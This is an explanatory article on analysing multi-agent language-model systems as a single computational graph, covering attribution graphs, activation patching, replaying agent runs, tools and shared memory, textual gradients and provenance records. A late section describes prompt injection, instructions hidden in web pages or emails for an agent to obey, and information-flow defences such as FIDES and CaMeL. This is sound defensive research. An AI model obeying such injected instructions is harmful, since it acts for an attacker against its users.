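# Treating a multi-agent language-model system as one computational graph for mechanistic analysis

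## What does it mean to treat several language models as one computational graph?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by identifying which internal quantities carry which information and how they combine into an output. Researchers developed its methods on single language models. Many systems now combine several language models that pass work to one another, mostly as written text, and that also run code, search the web or write to shared files. Treating such a system as one computational graph means representing all of its operations in a single diagram, from a multiplication inside one network to a message between two, and then asking whether the techniques that trace causes within a network still work across the whole diagram.

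Existing interpretability research gives only partial guidance on multi-agent systems. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Inputs in a multi-agent system are not fixed, because each model's input is partly another model's output.

In this setting, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with its own instructions and often tools. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary program code that builds the prompts, runs the tools, keeps track of state and calls the model again.

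### From tokens to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass the network takes in a sequence of tokens and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors. Each layer typically has an attention part, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The intermediate vectors are the network's activations. From the final vector at the last position the network computes a score $z_v$, or logit, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

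$$p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/T}}$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the tokens so far and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low.

Up to this point, the same tokens always give the same probabilities, apart from small numerical effects. Randomness enters when the surrounding software samples, or randomly draws, one token from the distribution. The software appends that token to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating this until it draws an end marker. One model call (a request and its full reply) may therefore consist of hundreds or thousands of forward passes. The sequence has a maximum length, called the context window. Because the network's weights normally stay the same during a run, everything specific to that run has to reach the model through this window, including instructions, earlier messages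 and the output of tools.

### Tracing causes inside one pass

The basic causal test is activation patching, which *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes as exchanging an activation for a corrupted one and measuring how much the prediction changes. A researcher runs the model on a prompt $x$ and on an altered prompt $x'$, perhaps with one name swapped. She then runs $x$ again, overwrites a single activation $h$ with its value from $x'$, and records how far some measure $m$ of the output moves, such as the logit of the correct answer:

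$$\Delta = m\big(x;\, h \leftarrow h(x')\big) - m(x)$$

A large $\Delta$ is evidence that the activation lies on a causal path to the answer. Each activation needs its own run, which gets expensive in a network with millions of them. Gradient-based attribution estimates all the effects together. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains networks, supplies the derivative of $m$ with respect to every activation, and then

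$$\Delta \approx \big(h(x')-h(x)\big)\cdot \nabla_h\, m(x).$$

This is a first-order approximation, so it can be very inaccurate for large changes. It also needs a usable derivative for every operation between $h$ and $m$, which is available inside a forward pass but not across token sampling.

A good probe supports the weaker claim that information is present at a given layer, and leaves open whether the network uses it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the model is about to call a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) makes this distinction by saying that linear probes test recoverability.

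A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components that accounts for a particular behaviour, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. The components can be single neurons, but these tend to respond to many unrelated concepts, so much recent work instead uses features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to something a person can recognise. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), builds circuits from such features. For each prompt, the researchers produce an attribution graph whose nodes are active features, input tokens, error terms and output logits, and whose edges are weighted by the influence of one node on another.

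The graph is computed on a replacement model, which is the original network with its MLPs replaced by a trained substitute made of sparse features. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. Correction terms for the prompt under study then make the outputs match exactly, and the attention patterns are held fixed at their values from the original pass. With these fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has weight $A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the connection strength on that prompt, and the weights of a feature's incoming edges add up to its input. The raw graph can have millions of edges even for a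 short prompt. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the same outputs can come from different mechanisms. To check whether the mechanisms match, they perturb features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. They report qualitative agreement, with some deviations.

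Freezing attention also leaves unexplained why the model attends to particular words. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original attribution graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output but did not show why the model attended to that word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly explained this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. When they suppressed the feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" on the "Sally" token, within the relevant attention heads only, the model stopped copying and predicted generic aunts' names. The method still does not automatically explain why the model did not attend to competing positions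 instead.

Attention is central to analyzing groups of agents, because a message from another agent is just more text in the context window, and the recipient's attention determines which parts of it have any effect. A graph with frozen attention could show that a phrase moved from another agent's message into the reply, but not why that phrase moved rather than a different one.

### The system graph

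An attribution graph stops at a single output token. The system graph continues past it, to cover all the model calls, messages, tool executions and memory reads and writes in one run. Its nodes are of three kinds:

- **Differentiable network operations** are the steps of a forward pass. The value of such a node is a known function of its inputs, and the function has a derivative that the analyst can compute, given access to the weights.
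- **Stochastic nodes** take their value from a random draw, $v \sim p(\cdot \mid \text{inputs})$. Every sampled token is one.
- **External operations** are everything else: a calculator, a database query, a web search, the harness's own code for cutting and joining text. Some are deterministic and some are not. In general they offer no derivative to work with.

Two agents in conversation seem to form a loop, since each one's output affects the other's, and causal analysis mostly assumes graphs without cycles. Unrolling the conversation in time removes the loop by giving each call its own node, so $A \leftrightarrows B$ becomes $A_1 \to B_1 \to A_2 \to B_2 \to \cdots$. A shared file can likewise be unrolled into a series of versions, and a single reply into a series of forward passes, each feeding a stochastic node that feeds the next pass. Unrolling also shows how dense the connections are.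 If ten calls run in sequence and each receives the full history, the graph has 45 message links, compared with nine if each call received only the previous call's output.

Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, gave an early statement of this picture. They treated chained model calls as a probabilistic program, meaning ordinary code in which some variables take random values. In their case the values are whole strings sampled from a language model. If $m_i$ is the string at node $i$ and $\mathrm{pa}(i)$ are the nodes that feed it, the program defines a joint distribution

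$$p(m_1,\dots,m_n)=\prod_i p\big(m_i \mid m_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}\big).$$

The graph can also include deterministic nodes, such as buffers that concatenate earlier strings, and a tool is a function call in the program. Because the code can loop until some condition holds, the graph's size and shape may be random. One example from Dohan and colleagues is a game of Twenty Questions between two agents. Bob asks yes-or-no questions about a hidden concept and Alice answers, and they exchange strings this way until Bob guesses right or runs out of turns. Dohan and colleagues sampled 50 conversations per concept from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and it solved 29% of the tasks.

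The framework was designed as a common language for inference and tuning, not for interpretability. It treats the language model behind each conditional probability in the product as a black box. Analysing the whole system mechanistically would mean studying the computation inside each model while keeping the outer program.

The product formula assumes that each message depends on everything earlier only through the text its sender received. This holds when each agent reads plain text and encodes it from scratch. Bai and Eisner (2025), in *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography*, show that the assumption can fail when agents save time by reusing one another's cached keys and values, the internal vectors that attention works on. Agent B can then gain indirect access to agent A's private context, because A computed the vectors for its message while attending to that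 context. This adds an edge to the graph even though the visible message is unchanged.

### Two agents and one word

A very small system makes the definitions concrete. Agent A examines a problem and sends B a single word. It sends "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" otherwise. Agent B then answers the problem, correctly with probability 0.9 after "yes" and with probability 0.2 after "no". The system's overall success rate is

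$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62.$$

In terms of the system graph, A's forward pass is a block of differentiable operations that ends in the probability 0.6. A stochastic node turns that probability into a word. The word enters B's context, B's network computes its own probabilities, and B's answer is another stochastic node. (A real answer would take many tokens, and therefore many passes and draws.)

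In any one run, B receives either "yes" or "no", never the number 0.6, and its chance of success is 0.9 after "yes" and 0.2 after "no". The 62% success rate describes many runs, and neither network holds that quantity during any of them. Failures occur in 38% of runs. In 32% of all runs, the failure comes after a "no", so about five in six failures follow that word. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether to attribute those failures to A for sending "no" or to B for handling it badly.

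### The case for looking at the whole

Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) argue for this programme in *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*. They say that failures of multi-agent systems arise from the flow of information between agents, so nobody can understand them by examining each agent separately. In toxic agreement, agents mirror and amplify one another's harmful statements. In groupthink, pressure to conform produces a consensus that the evidence does not support, even where the individual agents would have decided better alone. Lee and colleagues want researchers to find the internal components responsible, such as attention heads that copy harmful content from another agent or layers that suppress dissent, and to intervene on them without disrupting useful coordination.

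Lee and colleagues' paper is a position paper with no experiments of its own. Its worked example describes a hypothetical finding, in which two agents drift towards excluding "Group X" from a forum until someone dampens a copying head. Its evidence comes from other people's behavioural studies: Weng, Chen and Wang on conformity among language models; Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli on biases that emerge in populations of them; and Erisken and colleagues on ethical evaluations of isolated models that may not carry over to groups. Lee and colleagues say that work of this kind stays at the behavioural level, so the existence of cross-agent mechanisms that an analyst could isolate remains a conjecture in their paper.

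The failure can in principle be worked out from the agents separately, so the claim that single agents cannot reveal it also needs qualifying. In the two-agent example, anyone who knows A's probabilities and B's probabilities can calculate the 62% without connecting the two. The same is true in principle of any system that communicates only in text and has known tools and wiring, because its joint distribution is a product of terms that each belong to one call or one tool. An isolated test can still miss the failure because it lacks the right inputs. If B's developers tested it only with "yes" messages, they would correctly report 90% accuracy and see no sign of the trouble that A's other word will cause. Real messages run to hundreds of tokens, so no one can test an agent on all of them, and the rest of the system determines which ones it receives. I think this is a good reason to study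 the agents together, though it is weaker than the claim that group behaviour is irreducible.

### Five difficulties, one model or many

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, already pose much of the problem on a smaller scale. One can understand an ordinary model's computation as deterministic pathways through a single forward pass, while a reasoning model draws one trajectory from a distribution of possible ones (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025, *Thought Branches*). Slides also titled *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) list five things that make reasoning models hard to interpret: serial depth, randomness, discreteness, non-differentiability and an unclear unit of analysis. The slides don't elaborate on these difficulties and cover only a single model, but chaining agents makes all five worse.

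Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Within a single pass, it is roughly the number of layers, but each sampled token becomes input to the next pass, which extends the sequence. An 80-layer model that writes 500 tokens can run through 40,000 layers in sequence, and ten such calls in a row can run through 400,000. Ameisen and colleagues found that the errors of their replacement model can compound across the layers of a single pass, so the errors may grow larger over thousands of passes.

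The possible random outcomes multiply in a similar way. To estimate how much a sentence matters, Macar and colleagues regenerate everything after it 100 times. 100 full runs may also be enough to estimate how often a chain of agents succeeds. But finding the hop at which the outcome changed requires a distribution of continuations for each sampled message, and a full tree with 100 branches at each of three hops has a million endings.

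Because messages are discrete, small internal changes have either no effect or a large one. If A's probability of "yes" drops from 0.60 to 0.55 and the random draws stay the same, the message is unchanged in 95% of runs. In the other 5%, B receives the opposite word and its chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.2. More agents add more of these discrete steps in series, and some steps trigger all-or-nothing actions, such as deleting a file.

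Derivatives stop at each sampled token for the same reason, although statistical substitutes such as score-function gradients recover a derivative of the average outcome. With a single open model, the analyst can at least compute everything between the samples. But a group may include tools with no derivative, models with different vocabularies, and commercial models that return text but not activations.

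Choosing the unit of analysis is the least technical difficulty and perhaps the most stubborn. For a chain of thought, Macar and colleagues propose sentences, which they treat as replacements for intermediate activations, and they compare transplanting part of a reasoning text into another prompt with activation patching. In a group, the candidates also include whole messages, agents and coalitions of agents, and researchers disagree about which of them count as causes. The size of these systems alone makes some choice necessary. According to the Reuters report by Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Not all of them were necessarily exchanging messages, but even a single 500-token message between two agents would require 500 attribution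 graphs, each of which often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning.

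## How do tools, code, documents and shared memory fit into the graph?

A calculator, a search engine and a shared notebook are all external operations in the system graph, but they differ in how they turn inputs into outputs. *Maestro* (2025), a method for optimising agent systems, uses a general form for a node that also fits tools. The node takes an input and a configuration, and returns a probability distribution over outputs:

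$$F_v : X_v \times c_v \to \mathrm{Dist}(Y_v)$$

For a given input, a calculator puts all the probability on one output, while a live search engine spreads it over several. The search engine's distribution also shifts as its index changes, so the same query may return different pages next week. A model reads a retrieved document as ordinary input text, but an earlier operation selected that document from a large collection. Shared memory does hardly any computation, but it matters because it carries one agent's text to another agent that may read it much later.

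### A test suite that returns pass or fail

Deterministic code is in one respect the best-understood part of the graph, although its derivatives are almost useless. Anyone with the source can step through it and see exactly how an input becomes an output, which nobody can yet do for a large network.

Suppose agent A writes a line of a checkout program that applies a discount when an order's total is at least $c$. The test suite contains two tests: an order of 100 must get the discount, and an order of 99 must not. Writing 1 for pass and 0 for fail, the suite computes

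$$R(c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } 99<c\le 100\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Agent A mistakenly writes $c=110$, and the suite fails. It still fails if $c$ is 109 or 111, so $R'(110)=0$. The derivative is zero everywhere except at 99 and 100, where $R$ jumps and has no derivative. The first-order estimate of the effect of writing 100 instead is therefore $(100-110)\times 0=0$, but the actual change is $R(100)-R(110)=1$, so the gradient misses a line that decided the result. Other edits, such as replacing "at least" with "more than", have no derivative at all because there is nothing halfway between the two operators.

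The effect also reaches the next agent. If agent B sees only the test result, and merges the code with probability 0.9 after a pass and 0.05 after a fail, then correcting the line raises the chance of a merge by 0.85. If B also reads the code, the line affects B's decision through a second path, and the analyst has to measure both.

A drawback of intervention here is that the result depends on the replacement value. Changing 110 to 105 would also have shown no effect. In a smooth network, the gradient indicates which changes are worth trying, but here the analyst has to search for them. Reading the code helps a lot because the two tests reveal the interval from 99 to 100.

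### What it takes to replay a run

To measure the effect of an intervention in the middle of a run, the analyst has to restore everything before that point and let everything after it respond. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) restores the earlier steps with a technique adapted from software debugging. It records every nondeterministic input, re-executes the deterministic code around it, and supplies each model call's output from the record. Sending the same prompts again isn't enough, because hosted models vary even at temperature 0. Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, and the computation changes with the number of requests in a batch. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed did reproduce its outputs exactly.

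Recorded tool replies are safe to reuse only while the calls stay the same. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging multi-agent systems, the replay returns a recorded result only if the new request matches the recorded one, and any mismatch ends the replay. From the intervention onward, models and tools run live.

A small example shows what goes wrong without such a rule. A planner asks a researcher for the capital of Georgia, the country. The researcher searches and gets "Tbilisi". A writer, who sees both the planner's message and the search result, follows the result in 90% of runs and answers from the message in the rest. The analyst now changes the message to refer to the US state. Let $Y(m,r)$ be the probability that the writer answers "Atlanta" given message $m$ and search reply $r$, let $q(m)$ be the researcher's query, and let $R(q)$ be the reply to it. With a fresh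 search, the effect is

$$Y\big(m',R(q(m'))\big)-Y\big(m,R(q(m))\big)=1-0=1.$$

With the cached reply it is

$$Y\big(m',R(q(m))\big)-Y\big(m,R(q(m))\big)=0.1-0=0.1.$$

The cached replay understates the message's effect tenfold because it cuts the path through the search. The 0.1 is the message's direct effect with the search result held fixed, so it is wrong only if reported as the total effect. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes re-running an agent against a frozen tool response from replaying a live tool whose data have changed.

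The choice matters when someone wants to know which step caused a failure. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching for documents several times. They planted a fault at one search step, let the agent continue, and tested whether several diagnostic methods could find that step. Two of the methods repaired one step at a time, earliest first, and stopped when the final answer came out right. One kept the later steps as recorded, and the other regenerated them. When the fault was a changed fact in the second step's documents, the method that kept the later steps found it in 59% of 51 failures, compared with 14% for the method that regenerated them. For faults in the first step, the figures were 88% and 92% of 91 failures, respectively.

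The order of the repairs could also explain these results, which otherwise seem to favour frozen replies. If the method repairs the first step and regenerates the rest, the agent searches again in clean documents at the second step, and the planted fault can disappear. The method then wrongly identifies the first step as the cause. Pothuru and colleagues acknowledge that stopping at the first success can favour early steps, and they had not yet run the obvious control of regenerating the later steps without repairing anything. They also explain that frozen replies can mislead, because repairing the true cause may not help if later replies still carry its consequences. Repairing one of those later replies may instead fix the answer, so that the method identifies that reply as the cause.

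Live re-execution requires restoring the environment to its earlier state. Many coding agents roll back their files with Git. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that this undoes the file edits but leaves running processes as they are, so a debugging session may hold information about file versions that no longer exist. *Planarian* (2026) therefore saves the processes and the file system together, and *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context along with its environment. Not all tools for recording runs support interventions yet. *NovaFabric* (October 2026) has an experimental mode in which a substituted model reply reaches the re-run program, but a substituted tool reply changes only the saved output and so doesn't show what the agents would have done.

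An analyst has to simulate actions that cannot be repeated, such as sending an email or making a payment. A simple simulator is a table of stored results. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) looks up results by tool name and arguments, and returns a default reply if nothing matches. That is reasonable for scoring plans, but in a causal experiment, an intervention that changes a query to one missing from the table would also replace an informative reply with the default. *Gecko* (2026) instead generates plausible replies and keeps track of state between calls.

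It is uncertain how far such simulators can be trusted. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with the real ones on 50 recorded interactions, after rebuilding the state that existed before each. Simulators based on the tools' observed behaviour scored roughly three times as high on text similarity as those based only on documentation. But output with similar wording can still affect the next agent differently. *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites evidence that language models predict the results of programs less accurately as the number of interdependent state updates grows, so long runs are likely to be the hardest to simulate.

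### Shared memory as a delayed edge

Suppose agent A writes a client's budget into a shared file at step 3, and agent B reads the file at step 40. A message log would show no contact between them. The unrolled graph needs a path from A's call through successive versions of the file to B's call, and building that path requires a record of which version each agent read or wrote. Systems that attach security labels to tool data depend on the same links.

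Some frameworks make these versions easy to recover. In LangGraph, a widely used library for building agents, every node receives a shared state and returns updates to it, and the library can save checkpoints of the state (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). But ordinary code often overwrites an object in place, which destroys the earlier version. *Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan, 2024) describes a library that records Python programs as graphs but cannot trace in-place changes, and recommends copying the object and modifying the copy.

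Shared memory is also an exception to the rule that a recorded reply can be reused whenever the call matches. A request to read "notes.md" looks the same whatever the file contains. If the intervention changed an earlier write to the file, the recorded reply will be wrong, so the comparison must include the file's version.

An analyst can change what B reads at step 40, which isolates one edge, or what A wrote at step 3, which affects every later reader and anyone who learns of the budget from them. Pothuru and colleagues made the narrower kind of change. They altered the copy of a document that one agent had retrieved but left the underlying collection intact, so the agent could search again and find the true fact. The agents still answered correctly in 71% of cases when the fault was at the first step, 70% at the second and 27% at the third. A fault in the collection itself would probably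 be harder to recover from, but they leave that test to future work.

### Retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching for relevant documents and placing them in the model's context before it answers. The search is a separate operation with its own causes. In one common version, which Pothuru and colleagues also used, a small network turns the query and each document into unit vectors $e_q$ and $e_d$, and the software ranks documents by $e_q\cdot e_d$. The scores are differentiable, but the cut-off that determines which documents are kept is not. If the software keeps the top two documents and the best three score 0.82, 0.80 and 0.79, raising the third score by 0.02 replaces the second document with the third. Deleting a document likewise lets another one in, so the measured effect includes the effect of the replacement.

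Once the documents are in the context, circuit methods apply to the model that reads them. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used Ameisen and colleagues' method to build attribution graphs for Llama-3 8B Instruct on three sets of questions that require combining several passages. For each set, they took 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, as judged by another language model. They then added up the features at each token position, which makes thousands of graphs comparable but discards information about which concepts the features represent.

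Correct answers had longer paths through the graph, denser connections and less concentration on a single node. They also had more activity in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, while incorrect answers relied more on early layers. A classifier trained on the graphs predicted correctness 11.53% more accurately, on average across the three sets, than asking the model whether its own answer was right. Differences in question length or difficulty could produce some of these correlations.

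Guo and colleagues then ran an intervention on 667 questions whose context mixed relevant and irrelevant passages. In the incorrect answers, the question's tokens had less influence on one another in the early layers, and the question had more direct influence on answer text that matched the documents. The researchers therefore multiplied early attention among question tokens by 1.5, halved early attention to the retrieved text, and strengthened the link between the question and the generated answer in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. In one case, the question asked for the character an actor played. The unmodified model named the actor, and the modified model went on to give the character.

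The gain is good evidence that attention to the question matters, but weaker evidence for the particular diagnosis. The test compared the reweighted model only with the unmodified one, on a question set of the same construction and size as the one used for the diagnosis. A different reweighting of similar strength might have helped as much. The graphs also held attention fixed, so they couldn't show why the model attended too little to the question. The reading model's circuits don't explain why the search returned those passages.

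### Can written feedback stand in for a gradient?

Three systems from 2024 already represented agent workflows as computational graphs, with the aim of improving them. In GPTSwarm, by Zhuge, Wang and colleagues (2024), nodes are model calls or tool operations and edges carry their outputs. Each possible edge between agents has a probability $\theta_i$ of being present. The system samples $M$ graphs, measures the utility $\hat u(G_j)$ of each on a task, and estimates how the expected utility changes with the probabilities:

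$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[u(G)]\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat u(G_j)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(G_j)$$

This estimates a true gradient with respect to the wiring, not the text. In one test, Zhuge and colleagues mixed equal numbers of truthful agents and agents told to give wrong answers, and 200 rounds of optimisation brought the group's score back to about that of a single truthful agent. If an edge's probability falls towards zero, that is evidence that the channel does harm on average across tasks, but it doesn't identify which message did the harm in any one run.

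TextGrad, by Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), passes written criticism backwards. After an evaluation, a language model reads each variable $v$, the outputs $w$ that depend on it and the criticism of those outputs, and explains how to improve $v$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v}=\bigcup_{w\,\in\,\text{successors}(v)}\nabla_f\!\left(v,\,w,\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right)$$

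Every term in this notation is a piece of text, and the union collects the pieces. Another model call then uses them to rewrite $v$. In the checkout example, the feedback might be to lower the threshold to 100, which is more helpful than the true derivative of zero. On a set of hard programming problems, TextGrad raised GPT-4o's success rate to 36%, compared with 23% without feedback and 31% for an earlier method based on self-reflection.

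Trace, the library by Cheng and colleagues, sends back the part of the execution record that connects the adjustable parameters to the output, along with feedback on that output. A language model uses both to propose changes. Unlike criticism, the record is factual, since it contains the values the program computed, but the proposed change is still a model's interpretation of them.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call gradients "a metaphor for textual feedback". Written feedback is sampled from another model, so it varies with the critic's instructions and the random draw, whereas everyone who correctly computes the derivative of a function at a point gets the same number. Written feedback also has no magnitude, and a small step in its direction is not guaranteed to help.

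In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how closely optimizing prompts with textual gradients resembles gradient descent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three reasoning tasks. Training on wrong answers, which should ruin gradient descent, caused no significant loss of accuracy. Ten passes over 30 training examples produced no overfitting either, and the prompts never learned the wrong answers. The experiments could have missed small effects because they used 30 trials in the larger conditions and only five in the others. The gradient-like sequence of steps did help on one task, logic puzzles about liars, where it beat a single request for a better prompt.

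On the same puzzles, feedback led to an effective edit for a false reason, which makes it hard to treat the feedback as an explanation. Some of the puzzles have no determinable answer. A critic model wrongly gave a definite answer to one of these, and the resulting feedback claimed that such puzzles always have one. The new prompt told the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely, and accuracy rose because "unknown" was usually a wrong guess. Melcer and colleagues learned why the prompt worked by removing its sections one at a time. Written feedback can still serve as a hypothesis about what to change, which an analyst can test by making the edit and comparing it with an irrelevant edit over repeated runs. A successful test supports only the claim that the edit matters.

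Later work has mostly pursued performance. *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) defined this kind of feedback more formally, and *TextualVerifier* (2025) added a majority vote among model outputs as a check, which raised TextGrad's accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4%. A majority can agree on a mistaken explanation, so the check doesn't replace an intervention. *Generalizing Test-time Compute-optimal Scaling as an Optimizable Graph* (2025) updated edge probabilities, as GPTSwarm does, but with written feedback. Optimising the wiring has brought modest benefits. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) found that GPTSwarm's method saved computation more than it improved results, and that better prompts contributed more.

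*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026) is more useful for analysing runs because it distinguishes between a reusable template, the graph that a particular run realises, and the trace of what happened in that run. According to *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), most production frameworks still work within developer-defined templates. An analyst can often find the possible edges in the source code, but needs the trace to determine which of them carried anything in a given run.

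## How much can records of data flow explain without opening the models?

A good trace of a run lists the inputs and outputs of every operation. An analyst can use it to follow an answer back to the messages and documents that fed into it. This doesn't require access to any model's weights, so it works even with commercial models that return only text. But the trace doesn't show which parts of its input a language model used, and the model may have ignored most of them.

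Such a record is called provenance. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, defines a common format for it with three basic kinds of node. An entity is a piece of data or some other thing, an activity is a process that uses entities and generates new ones, and an agent is a person or program responsible for an activity. PROV's agents therefore include people and ordinary software as well as language models.

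### A record of one payment

Suppose a user asks two agents to pay a supplier's invoice. Agent A finds the invoice with a search tool and tells agent B the amount, and B writes the payment order. The record has four activities:

| Activity | Responsible agent | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first model call | A | user's request | search query |
| Document search | A | search query, invoice | retrieved text |
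| A's second model call | A | user's request, search query, retrieved text | message to B |
| B's model call | B | B's instructions, message to B | payment order |

PROV's links point backwards in time, from the payment order to B's call, from that call to A's message, and so on back to the invoice. Following them in the opposite direction shows everything a faulty invoice could have affected.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to cover AI agents, model calls, tool executions, prompts and responses, along with details such as the model's name and temperature. Some agent frameworks already log prompts and responses, but typically separately from the rest of the work, which makes it hard to connect a reply with a simulation that later depended on it.

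Researchers tried the system on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Before each layer, a physics model explores possible control decisions, an analysis routine scores them, and an agent based on GPT-4o picks one. That decision informs the one for the next layer. A print can have thousands of layers, so one bad decision can affect a long series of later ones, and researchers can use the record to find the affected decisions. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

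Souza and colleagues want to use such a record to find out, among other things, which input data led an agent to a particular decision. The record can only narrow this down to the inputs the agent had.

### What a path establishes

If the record is complete, changing an item $x$ can affect another item $y$ only when a directed path runs from $x$ to $y$. Without such a path,

$$p\big(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x=x')\big)=p(y),$$

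where $\mathrm{do}(x=x')$ means that the analyst sets $x$ to $x'$ and lets the rest of the run follow. This comes directly from writing the run as a product of one probability per node, as Dohan and colleagues did, because neither the term for $y$ nor the terms for anything upstream of it contain $x$. It's a strong conclusion for a method that requires no knowledge of what happens inside the models.

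A path shows only that influence was possible. Suppose B's instructions give a fixed monthly fee of €400, and B pays that amount whatever A writes. The invoice still has a path to the payment order, but no effect on it. If B instead copies the amount from A's message, the invoice determines the payment, but the table of activities is the same.

Complete records are also harder to keep than they seem. A log of messages would miss the private context in the cached keys and values that Bai and Eisner studied. A log of writes would miss information conveyed by inaction. Suppose an agent reads a confidential report and closes a public support ticket only if the report mentions a repair. If it doesn't, the agent leaves the ticket open, and the log contains nothing that connects the report to the ticket. Yet the report determined the ticket's status, and anyone who sees the open ticket can learn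 something about the report. To capture this, the graph needs a new version of the ticket at every point where the agent could have changed it, even if the contents stayed the same.

### Labelling data by its origins

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with a summary of its origins instead of keeping a full record. Software checks the label before the system acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent that Microsoft researchers designed to resist prompt injection using this approach. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping that an agent will obey them.

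The simplest labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted. An output inherits the combined label of all its inputs,

$$\ell_{\text{out}}=\ell_1\sqcup\ell_2\sqcup\dots\sqcup\ell_n,$$

where $\sqcup$, called the join, gives the more restrictive of two labels, so $T\sqcup U=U$. In the invoice example this works as follows:

1. The software labels the user's request T and the invoice, which came from outside, U.
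2. The retrieved text inherits U from the invoice.
3. A's second call reads both the request and the retrieved text, so its message to B gets $T\sqcup U=U$.
4. B reads that message, so the payment order is also U.
5. A policy allows payments only if the order is T, and the software refuses to make this one.

The refusal would be the same for a genuine invoice, because the policy depends on where the text came from rather than on what it contains.

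Labels can hold more than one bit. An integrity label can be the set of everyone who might have written some of the data, and the join of two such labels is their union. A confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read the data, and the join is then the intersection. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one file and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both. A label listing possible writers is close to a compressed provenance record, since it preserves who could have contributed but not the route the data took.

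Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee for explicit flows, in which data pass directly from one place to another. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the agent's choice and order of tool calls, which is the same gap as in the support-ticket example. Closing that gap would practically mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, represents the language model's plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains, CaMeL labels inputs by their provenance and checks each tool call when the program runs, while treating the language model as a black box. Such a program is easier to follow than a conversation because its variables show which value goes into which call. But Python's exceptions, dynamic types and ability to inspect its own code make the flows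 difficult to verify in advance, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends a dedicated language with bounded loops and simple conditions. In later theoretical work, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) treats FIDES as a form of access control and sketches how to combine it with a broader access-control layer of policies and tools.

### When almost everything carries the label

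Attention allows any token in the context to affect every token the model writes afterwards. Unless someone can show that an input had no effect, the output has to inherit that input's label, such as "untrusted". After an agent reads one untrusted page, all its later messages are therefore labelled untrusted, and so are the later messages of every agent that reads them. If an agent reads 20 documents and each has an independent 10% chance of being untrusted, its context ends up untrusted in $1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$ of runs. This causes false alarms in security monitoring. It is a bigger problem for explanation, because a label carried by nearly every message is little use for finding the one that mattered.

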